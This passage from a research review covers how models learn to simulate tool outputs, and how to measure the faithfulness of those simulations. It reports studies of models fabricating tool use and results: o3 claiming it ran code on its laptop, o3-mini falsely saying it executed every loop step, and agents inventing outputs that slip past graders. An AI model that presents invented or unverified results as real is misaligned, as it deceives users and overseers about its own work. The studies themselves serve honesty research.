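M is zero if the model simulates nothing, so an answer without a simulated result earns less reward than an equally correct answer with one. That may be why the model kept writing tool requests after the harness had stopped running them.

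The training also teaches the model to reason from its simulated results. A second copy of the model sees the real tool output, and training moves the first copy's word choices towards those of the second. The training skips cases where the second copy gets the answer wrong.

The table compares the finished model, tested without tools, to its starting point and to the same model after reinforcement learning without tools. The last column gives the best score among five other models that use tools.

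| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained without tools | Tool-to-Self, no tools | Best of five tool users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 69.7 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| V\* (small details) | 78.5 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 8K (large images) | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 22.7 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

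Tool-to-Self beat training without tools on all 13 benchmarks. Its 11.9-point lead on V\* is partly due to the comparison model getting worse during training. Models that used tools still scored higher than Tool-to-Self on OCRBench and V\*, where Cui and colleagues think the tools may supply information that the model does not have. Running without tools was 3.6 times faster than running with them.

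The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The average score covers 11 of the benchmarks, and the internalization rate is for computation-bound questions.

| Version | Average score | Internalization rate | Match with real tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No reward for matching | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
| No second copy | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
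| No output prediction in the worked examples | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| All tools removed at once, at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| Penalty for each tool call | 71.9 | 0.13 | not reported |

The full method produced an internalization rate about three times what ordinary tool training had reached by its end. Training the model to write the tool's output made more difference than any other part of the method. Penalizing the model for tool calls, a simpler way to discourage tool use, produced a rate no better than ordinary tool training did.

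Cui and colleagues also asked whether the model gained new abilities or only became more likely to give answers it could already produce. In the second case, the starting model should catch up given enough attempts. They compared pass@k scores on DocVQA, MathVision and MME, a test of general image understanding. Tool-to-Self was still ahead at 256 attempts on all three, and its lead widened on MathVision.

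This is reasonable evidence that the training as a whole added something. It does not show how much of the gain came from the tools, because the starting model had not been trained on the worked examples or with reinforcement learning. A pass@k comparison with the model trained without tools would be more informative.

### Turning tool results into written reasoning

*Tool-to-Self* removes the tools while the model practises. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model master its tools first, then rewrites its successful sessions as reasoning without tool calls. The four tools locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances, and determine which way an object faces or how a camera moved. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, first imitates a larger model's tool use and then improves through reinforcement learning.

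In the final stage, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rewrites each tool result from about 42,000 of the smaller model's successful sessions as ordinary sentences. It does this without seeing the correct answer, so it cannot adjust the evidence to fit. It then condenses the sentences into a short argument that leads to the answer. The smaller model trains on these arguments with no tools available. It also trains on the original sessions to preserve its skill with the tools.

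Zhou and colleagues tested each stage on their own benchmark of 516 six-choice questions, where guessing would score about 17%.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 37.2 | 90.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
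| The same, plus the final stage | 72.7 | 91.3 |

Learning to use the tools well barely raised the tool-free score. Practice without them raised it much more, although Ma and colleagues had found that the two kinds of training worked equally well. One possible reason is that these tools handled most of the visual analysis, so a model that could call them had little need to judge distances or outlines itself. The final stage raised the tool-free score by 32.6 points without lowering the score with tools.

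When the final stage used only the answers, the tool-free score was 52.7, so the gain did not come just from extra training on questions with known answers. The written evidence accounts for most of the difference. However, a much larger model wrote that evidence, and training on it may have passed on some of that model's own skill as well as the tool results.

Gains were smaller on benchmarks that contributed no training questions. On two of these, MMSI and DA-2K, the gains were between 6.5 and 12.7 points. The training set included 10,000 questions from MindCube, a benchmark about combining several views of a scene, and the tool-free score on MindCube's test questions rose from 29.3% to 73.8%. Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark also takes the images for more than a third of its questions from MindCube.

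Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the model could reproduce the tools' outputs. They showed it 1,000 new examples, asked for the result in the tool's format, and scored each reply from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the real output. For distances, the score is 100 × e^(−error), where the error is a fraction of the tool's distance, so an estimate that is 20% off scores about 82. During the final stage, the average score over the four tools rose from 45.6 to 61.6, while the tool-free benchmark score rose from 40.1% to 74.0%. The model therefore answers most questions correctly with only a rough version of the tools' output, which is often enough for a six-choice question about which of two objects is farther away.

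### From images to code and search

Evidence for the same effect in text is thinner. The closest comparison is *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026). It trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use Python and a search tool, in order to teach them when a call is worth making.

Their method gives separate credit to each segment of a session: writing a tool call, extracting the useful part of the result, and giving the final answer. After each segment, a second component, the critic, estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. The segment's credit is the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after a good search, and drops to 0.4 when the model copies the wrong fact from the results. The search receives a credit of 0.3, and the copying receives −0.2. If the final answer is still correct, the last segment receives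 the remaining 0.6.

After this training with Python, the models' scores without tools hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems included in the training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 91.6% to 91.4% and the smaller one from 85.3% to 85.6%.

However, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.5% on GSM8K with tools, almost exactly its score without them, so there was little for it to internalize. A task on which the interpreter makes a large difference would be a better test. Kumar and colleagues also checked tool-free performance on general knowledge, truthfulness and text prediction, and again found almost no change. They did not check it on the search benchmarks where their tools helped most.

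One experiment tested what happens when search fails on 200 questions that the models could answer from memory. The larger model had not become dependent on search for these questions. It scored 85.5% with working search, 83.0% when search returned nothing and 78.0% when search returned garbled text.

The vision results give some reason for optimism about code. The model receives a self-contained program as complete text, so predicting its output is computation-bound. Meta's training on interpreter traces resembles the most valuable part of *Tool-to-Self*, learning to write what the tool would return. But Meta's models learned from recordings rather than by practising with an interpreter that the harness gradually withdrew. The obstacle also differs, because an image tool's output is often a few words or numbers, while a program may need thousands of exact steps.

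Seeing a tool work within a single session does not replace training. The two smaller models that Koplow and colleagues tested fell to chance level once they lost code execution. They had practised the method only once, on one problem, and their weights had not changed.

For search, the low rate on blurred images is the better guide, because search mostly supplies information the model lacks. Training can teach the model particular facts if the search results are part of the text it learns to predict, but the model only memorises those facts, which doesn't help it with questions that depend on others. Toolformer's small gains on general knowledge fit this.

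A model can still get better at retrieving what it has stored, as Llama-3.1-8B did with self-search training. This training worked better when the model did not learn to predict the search results, whereas in *Tool-to-Self* predicting the tool's output helped more than anything else. This is probably because the *Tool-to-Self* model was learning from a real tool's output, while the self-search model would have been learning from its own recollections, including the wrong ones.

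## Invented tool calls and invented results

Researchers who train a model to write what a withheld tool would have returned know that no tool ran, but a user who reads "I ran the code and it printed 24" does not. A model that presents simulated or guessed output as real fabricates tool use, and it misleads the user even when the output happens to be right.

### Code run on an imaginary laptop

In April 2025 the AI research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no code tool, yet in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 supplied a number and described the program that had supposedly tested it. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error and said the original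 was lost.

The 71 is a count rather than a rate. Transluce wrote some conversations by hand and had another model generate many more to provoke false claims, so ordinary users may have encountered such claims much less often. Transluce also found that false claims of having used code tools were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Transluce proposed several causes but did not test them. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to fill gaps with plausible text or to go along with a user who assumes that the model can run code. Others are specific to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has the tool after losing access, and imagining the tool's output may even help it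 reach the right answer. OpenAI's software also removed the model's reasoning from the context after each turn, so when a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model had no record to consult and invented a story about a laptop.

A similar problem occurred in Pai and Xian's MD5 runs, where the model usually failed once the harness stopped returning its reasoning. But missing reasoning cannot explain a false claim in o3's first answer, because the reasoning was still in the context then.

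People call this behaviour lying, hallucination or habit. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, separates honesty from accuracy, which is whether the model's beliefs are correct. On that view, a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model believes. A hallucination is a false statement that the model shows no sign of having recognised as false. A habit is something the model learned to write in training and keeps writing where it does not fit. Since habit describes where a statement came from, a habitual statement can also be a lie or a hallucination. Transluce could read o3's answers but not its full reasoning, so the transcripts do not show which of these o3's claim about the laptop was.

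### Claiming to have checked every factor

An example from Halstead and Westover comes closer to showing what the model had registered. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short Python program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 and told it to carry out the program exactly as written, without skipping steps, and then report whether it had skipped any.

The program tries every whole number d, starting from 2. If d divides the number, the program records d and continues with the quotient. It stops when d² is larger than what is left, and records what is left as the last factor. Here no d divides the number until 1,861, which leaves 3,407. The next d is 1,862, whose square is far above 3,407, so the program stops and prints 1861 and 3407. That takes 1,860 passes through the loop. If the number had been prime, the program would have needed 2,517.

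A model that got each pass right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,860 without an error only about 16% of the time. It could find the same factors with less work by trying only prime divisors, which takes 284 divisions, or by guessing a factor and checking it by multiplication. If it then claimed to have executed all 1,860 passes, it would be lying even if the factors were correct.

o3-mini usually got the answer wrong as well. It almost always concluded that the number was prime, and it frequently assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In one conversation, the summary of its reasoning showed it reaching an answer through quick checks, recognising that it had broken the instruction, and then deciding to tell the user the opposite. Halstead and Westover acknowledge that they chose this example because it was so blatant. "Lying" fits it better than any other case in this section,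 because the contrary information appears in the model's own reasoning. The evidence is still a summary of that reasoning, which may leave things out.

They suggest that OpenAI's training method, deliberative alignment, encourages such claims. During reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. A false claim to have followed the instructions can therefore score higher than an honest admission, provided the answer looks right.

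To test this, they ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on o1 and on o1-preview, which they believed OpenAI had trained without that stage. o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the program in 61 runs and admitted that it had not in 60. o1 made the false claim in 123 runs and the admission in 3. The remaining runs made no claim or hit a usage limit. The text of the post gives much lower rates of lying, 6.7% and 27%, which do not match its table. The difference between the models is large, but they may also have differed in other parts of their training.

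If models make false claims when they are confident of the answer, removing a hint about the answer should make them more honest. Deleting a comment that described the number as prime had that effect on o3-mini, but the results for two other models count against the explanation. With o1-preview, false claims rose from 12 to 15 and admissions fell from 11 to 3. With o1, false claims rose from 26 to 30.

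The prompts also put pressure on the model. Halstead and Westover wonder whether a request to check some 2,500 factors by hand is so absurd that a model treats it as an invitation to lie. In another prompt, they demanded confirmation that the model had really run the code and not "simulated" it. A model without an interpreter cannot truthfully confirm this, however carefully it traces the program.

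### Tools the model was never given

Yin and colleagues measured how often models invent tools, and whether training them to reason makes them do so more often. Their benchmark covers 296 tools, each with two requests that a model cannot answer from memory. In the first, the user names a tool, but the harness offers none. In the second, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the harness offers only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judges each response, counting it as a hallucination if it invents a tool or, for the second request, tries to use the irrelevant one.

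They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, both with and without a written reasoning step before each call. The last column gives the average reward on those tasks.

| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Tool-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
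| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

General damage to the model does not explain the jump. After training with reasoning, the model followed instructions almost as well as before, and its score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase. But the model that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its reward shows, so it may have acquired a stronger habit of calling them. Such a habit would not fully explain the increase, because the model's hallucination rates also rose when the researchers trained it on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools.

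The evidence is weaker when the same model is compared with reasoning off and on. With no tool available, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.1% to 5.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 5.1% to 8.8%, which is only 4 and 11 more responses out of 296. With the irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose more, from 36.2% to 56.8%. So training a model to reason can greatly increase invention, at least in small models from 2024 and 2025, but letting a trained model reason may add little.

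Telling the trained model not to use any tool outside its list only lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the tool-task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. In these pairs, the good response admitted that a tool was missing, or called the tool if it was there.

Calling a missing tool is aptly called a "habit" here, because training had rewarded tool calls and a plain instruction hardly changed the behaviour. The invented output that follows is a hallucination by the definition above, because the study does not show that the model had registered the tool as missing. In the first test, the user's request implies that the tool exists.

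### Tools that return nothing usable

Sethi and colleagues studied a different problem, in which tools run but always return unusable data. They wrote 1,024 requests asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance or the stock of a product. Retrying a call returned the same result. The main analysis covers 688 requests that the tool, as described, should have been able to answer.

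When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Most of these stated a value that the result did not support. The rest gave a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances when the model had a tool for looking them up. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
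|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable information | ok | 18.6% |
| A result without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |

These figures probably overstate how often the model made up a believable value. The researchers also count a response as fabrication if it repeats the unusable text as the answer, for example "The current balance is #Zx!!", which would deceive few users. The two highest rates occur where the tool replaced the value with something the model could repeat, and the researchers do not count repeated and invented values separately.

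A general willingness to deceive would not easily explain the last row, since a model disposed to always give the user a number could have invented one after a timeout too. More likely, Gemini 2.5 Flash often did not infer that the tool had failed, so "hallucination" describes most of these answers better than "deception". The false excuses are harder to classify, but they were rare.

The dishonest share also depended on the system prompt. It was 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a software framework for building agents, although the researchers ran the CrewAI test slightly differently. They examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

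Sethi and colleagues compared three remedies. Adding an instruction to verify the tool's result reduced dishonest responses to 6.5%, and replacing the original instruction with one to verify reduced them to 4.5%. Requiring the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED worked best, cutting dishonest responses from 97 to 6, or 0.9%. They attribute the difference to the prompt naming something the model may do instead of answering. Software can also read the status line and intercept failed answers before they reach the user.

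The status line also helped with other prompts, reducing the rate with CrewAI's prompt from 28.3% to 6.1% on a separate part of the benchmark. But every tool call failed, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would write FAILED when the tool had worked. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as the model it was judging, and the researchers checked its labels against a human's on only 30 responses.

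Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable. A warning like this would make a simulated result honest.

Bug reports suggest that the problem persists in a newer model. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent user, collects complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. In one complaint, the agent had sent several tool calls at once, and some were cancelled or seemed to return nothing. The model then invented the missing output and an instruction from the user. Such reports don't show how often this happens, but the trigger resembles the unflagged failures in the experiment.

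### A harness that accepts answers too early

Some fabricated results come as much from the harness as from the model. Toolformer's software interrupted the model after each request so that the tool could run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used a harness that did not interrupt the model. The prompt instructed models to write an action, wait for its result and eventually write a final answer. If a model wrote the action and the final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and ended the session without running the action.

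For instance, a model asked about the weather in Mumbai could write a proper request to the weather tool and then go straight on to a final answer, making up the temperature instead of getting it from the tool.

Gurram tested 13 models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools, giving each model 50 or 200 tasks. The share of sessions in which a model reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum estimates, because the rule used to detect fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found.

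For the nine proprietary models, 469 sessions contained no executed call. In 462 of those sessions, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output. Changing the interface could make a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of sessions with this harness and in 93.5% with the structured tool-call format.

The harness made it possible for models to invent tool calls and results, but the models behaved differently. The next table shows the judge's labels for only the sessions with no executed tool call.

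| Model | Sessions without a call | Fabricated a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 24 (86%) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 | 131 (69%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 | 46 (57%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 29 (24%) |

A model in this position can leave a placeholder, state what it intends to do, or decline instead of inventing a result. GPT-4o-mini skipped the tool more often than GPT-4.1-mini but usually did not invent a result, so the harness is not solely responsible for fabrication.

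The main experiment used simulated tools, so Gurram also ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks with both simulated and real tools. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of sessions with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Simulated tools were therefore not the main reason for the fabrication, at least on those tasks.

Invented results can also pass both automated and human grading. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under simple text matching, because its answers mentioned the right city or event, but only 5.6% under a stricter check that compared each answer with the tools' actual outputs. Human graders, who saw only a short description of each task, disagreed with the stricter check in at least eight sessions where the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool.

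In most of these sessions, the model predicted the result that should follow its request, as language models do, and the harness passed the prediction to the user, so "lying" is a poor description. Gurram suggests that developers stop generation after each action or reject any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run. Those changes would remove much of the fabrication without retraining the model.

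### Calls to tools from training

A model can invent a tool call without inventing a result. For *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) examined public logs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fixing software bugs. The model had called apply_patch 860 times, although the harness did not offer it. apply_patch is a real file-editing tool, and the pattern suggests that the model learned to use it in training. When Mavrin added the tool to the harness, the failed calls disappeared.

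To find out what other tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b had learned, Mavrin gave it 651 pieces of reasoning from the logs with no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. The most common was container.exec, which runs commands, at 4.8%, followed by a tool for listing the files in a repository, at 3.4%.

Asking the model about its tools was much less reliable than watching it work. When asked to list the tools in one group, it named more than 170, most of them in fewer than 2% of its replies. It mentioned delete_file in 8.8% of replies but never called it in 1,201 trials without tool definitions. Mavrin treats tools that the model describes but never calls as made up. Tools it calls repeatedly with consistent inputs are probably ones it trained with.

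"Habit" describes the apply_patch calls well, because the model requested a real tool in the wrong setting and nothing in the study suggests that it claimed the edits had worked. The tool names in its lists are closer to hallucination. Defining the missing tool fixes a habitual call if that tool exists, but developers have nothing to supply when the model has made the tool up.

The habit may also have affected test scores. The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, listed gpt-oss-120b at 26%, below the 62.4% that OpenAI had published. With the familiar tools and OpenAI's message format, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, close to its published 60.7%. Mavrin changed both the tools and the format, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

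### What developers reported in 2026

Developers have begun to test models for invented tools before release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on "input hallucination", in which a model acts as though it has a tool or information it lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, describes one test that used prompts requiring an unavailable tool. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 61.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the highest-scoring earlier model.

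The older models often wrote both a fake tool call and a fake result, as if a command line or database had responded. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the same kind of prompt, so it still invented something in about one response in ten. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, did better than larger ones, which suggests that general ability alone does not remove the problem.

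Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that these two versions of one model were less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic also used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In a shared set of training environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The episodes were not chosen for missing tools, so these rates can't be compared with the results for unavailable tools.

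Despite the progress on false reports, the same card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something it knew was false.

OpenAI has found related behaviour in its own models. Forkast reports that the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model editing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. An earlier OpenAI system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, includes a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a deceptive behaviour that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A harness log could expose the false verification, because it would contain no matching computation. The log alone would not expose the calculator behaviour, since that tool call did run.

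## Measuring how faithful a simulated tool is

A harness log can show that no tool ran, but it doesn't measure the fidelity of the output the model wrote instead. Fidelity is how closely a simulated tool's output matches what the real tool would return for the same input. It has three levels, and a simulation can pass at one level and fail at another. The table applies these levels to the earlier loop that multiplied 2, 3 and 4.

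| Level | What a pass looks like | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The model gives 24 | The model may have recalled that four factorial is 24 |
| Intermediate outputs | The trace shows 2, 6 and 24 | The model may have known the answer and filled in steps to fit |
| Cause | Changing the 6 in the trace would change the answer | The steps may be wrong |

If a model writes 5 instead of 6 and continues from that error to an answer of 20, it passes only at the causal level, because its steps produced its answer but both are wrong.

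### Right outputs, wrong steps

When a tool stores data, checking only the visible output of its simulation can miss many errors. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current contents of a small database, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to write the message the tool would return and list every change to the data. On the 300 cases in which the data changed, GLM-5 got the message exactly right 81.7% of the time but the data only 21.3% of the time. No model got the data right in more than 23% of these cases.

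When they got the data wrong in cases with at least three changes, four of the models still wrote a perfect message 50–64% of the time. For example, a model simulating a purchase might report success but leave the entry out of the transaction log. Nothing looks wrong until a later call needs that entry. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so they might do better when they can trace the code first.

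Exact matching can also be too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got the data right but matched only 15% of the error messages, because it left out the structure around the text. Some fields, such as a timestamp from the system clock, depend on information the model doesn't have, so no amount of tracing would produce them. *SynthTools* (2025) reports much higher fidelity, with a simulator that matched the real result in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from details such as whether a tool checks the user's login before or after it checks the inputs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scores format separately from verifiable content, consistency with earlier calls and realism, so a missing bracket doesn't count the same as a wrong number.

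For code, the gap between final answers and full traces can be just as large. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on short programs in a simplified version of C, with the formal rules of the language in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both predicted the final values of the variables correctly at least 99% of the time, but at most 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces and 20% of GPT-5-mini's were completely correct. A correct trace had to give the values and name every formal rule in order, so some failures were probably wrong rule names rather than wrong arithmetic.

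A model can also trace a program correctly and then report the wrong result. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) sorted the failures of four 2025 reasoning models into nine types. Computation errors were the most common, but misreporting after a correct trace accounted for about 8% of the failures on valid inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". The study examined only failed predictions, so it could not count correct answers that followed a faulty trace.

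### Checking whether a simulation hangs together

The CES study, *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, tries to detect those correct answers. It scores both the predicted values of variables and the coherence of the simulation. A simulation is coherent if it follows the ordinary logic of execution, even if its values are wrong.

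Suppose x starts at 7, and a program adds 10 to x only if x is greater than 5, then prints x. A model that predicts that the condition is false but that the program prints 17 is incoherent. The output is correct but cannot follow from the predicted path, so the model must have reached it some other way. If the model instead misreads x as 3 and predicts that the condition is false and the program prints 3, it is coherent but wrong. In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already criticised earlier benchmarks for ignoring this kind of consistency.

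Across 16 models, 81.4% of simulations on HumanEval programs were coherent, but only 46.9% of the coherent ones gave the correct output. About 38% of all simulations were therefore coherent and correct, while 43% were coherent but wrong. The remaining 19% were incoherent, so any correct outputs among them are not evidence that the model simulated the program.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most incoherent, mainly because they took natural-language shortcuts. They presumably inferred what a function was for and answered from that instead of following the code line by line. Stronger models have more shortcuts available, so a model with more accurate outputs does not necessarily simulate better.

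The study also compared results across tests that take the same or different paths through a program. A model that follows the code should do about equally well on two tests that take the same path. The researchers rated the models' consistency as random in 48.9% of cases, weak in 45.4%, and strong in the remaining 6% or so.

A coherent trace does not establish where an answer came from, because a model can recall the output first and then write one that leads to it.

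### Testing whether the steps produced the answer

To test whether a written step affects the answer, a researcher has to change the trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct answers with written reasoning, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In the loop, a researcher might change "total = 6" to "total = 5". A final answer of 20 would show that the answer depended on that line, while 24 would show that the line did not determine it.

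Changing a written step in GSM8K's school mathematics problems led Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, and the model usually answered as if the step were unchanged. The rate was 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard and reached 64.5% when the researchers changed numbers in that benchmark's multi-step arithmetic. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps matter more as a task gets harder for the model. The kind of change also seems to matter, because misleading statements in words caused errors in at most 24.2% of cases on the same arithmetic. A test of a simulated interpreter should therefore change values.

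The share of wrong answers is the most reliable figure here. A model judged the other continuations, and the share it classed as silently ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

A more basic problem is that a model can recover from a changed line even if its original answer depended on the original line, because it can recompute that line from the problem, which is still in the context. The test shows how tightly a trace constrains what comes next. Jia and Mu distinguish this from whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation.

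*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into sufficiency and necessity. Written steps are sufficient if they determine the answer, and necessary if the model could not have reached it directly from the prompt. Turning reasoning off gives a rough test of necessity. In the October 2026 benchmark of exact program outputs, gpt-5.6-sol answered 93.0% of the shorter runs correctly with reasoning and 46.2% with it off, so the written steps may have been unnecessary for up to half of its correct answers. They are more likely to be necessary in a long computation, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation without writing.

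### A paired test

Fidelity measures how good the simulation is. To find out how much of the tool the simulation replaces, a researcher needs to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool. A careful comparison has five steps.

1. Generate new inputs at random, so that the model cannot have seen the answers. For search, use questions about events after its training.
2. Run the model with the tool on, and record every call and result.
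3. Run it again on the same tasks with the tool withheld, and report whether the tool's description stays in the prompt.
4. Whenever the model simulates a call, run the real tool on that exact call and keep the result hidden from the model.
5. Compare the final answers, then compare each simulated output with its hidden counterpart.

The fourth step matters because the model may write a different program when it has no interpreter. Its simulated output has to match what that program would return, not the output from the other run. Cui and colleagues used this comparison with hidden results as a training reward, and it also works as a test. The real tool should run on a copy of the data with a fixed clock, or the reference output will contain values that nobody could predict.

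Both conditions also need the same token limit. A simulated run can need far more text than a real call, so if the limit is low, the test mostly measures whether the trace fits. Researchers should set a generous limit and report how many runs hit it. A fair comparison is feasible, at least for the smaller models that Koplow and colleagues tested on the Boolean circuit task. At depth 31, those models' average token use with and without tools differed by no more than about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with tools. For the frontier models, the study drew circuits from the same pool in both conditions, which makes the comparison close to a paired test of final answers.

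To claim that a simulation is as good as the tool, a researcher must show that any difference between them falls within a margin chosen beforehand. Finding no difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will rarely detect one. Gurram set a margin of 10 percentage points for the difference in how often models fabricated results with simulated and real tools, then tested whether the difference was within that margin in both directions.

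### Guesses, memory, refusals and unfinished runs

A score without tools can be misleadingly high if the answers are easy to guess. The simplest control is to use a task with many possible answers, such as the circuit task, which has 220. But a model can also beat chance by using only part of the problem. To check for this, Koplow and colleagues built programs that were given only the examples, only the known terms, or parts of both, and ran them on 2,000 random circuits at each depth. From depth 31 on, none of these programs could solve the task. At shallower depths, partial information sometimes helps, so chance may be too low a baseline there.

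New inputs prevent a model from recalling an answer, but it may still rely on what such programs usually do. Thimmaiah and colleagues controlled for this by changing the language. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from a rare ancient script. In both versions, the prompt defined the new meanings. The table shows accuracy on final values under one of their two sets of formal rules.

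| Model | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |

The first three models look equally good on normal programs and differ clearly only when the symbols are swapped. Swapping hurt three of the four models more than unfamiliar symbols did, which suggests that those models had trouble overriding the usual meaning of +, not just reading strange notation. But a drop on the swapped version does not prove that a model failed to simulate the normal one, because people who can add well would also make mistakes if + meant minus.

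A simulation's accuracy score depends on whether refusals and unfinished runs are counted in the total. Suppose a model without its interpreter declines 60 of 100 tasks and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It is correct on 75% of the tasks it attempts and on 30% of all tasks. The first figure measures how far to trust a simulation when the model offers one, and the second measures how much of the work it can do. The 75% should not be compared with a score for all 100 tasks with the tool on, because the model has probably declined the hardest ones. Refusals should also be reported separately from errors, because declining is the honest response to a computation the model cannot do.

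*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports accuracy both with missing responses excluded and with them counted as wrong. The provider returned no response for 49 of the 11,200 planned predictions, 47 of them from gpt-5.6-sol with reasoning off. Counting those 47 as wrong lowers that setting's overall score only slightly, from 25.2% to 24.5%. The choice matters far more in a case like Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, where most runs never finished.

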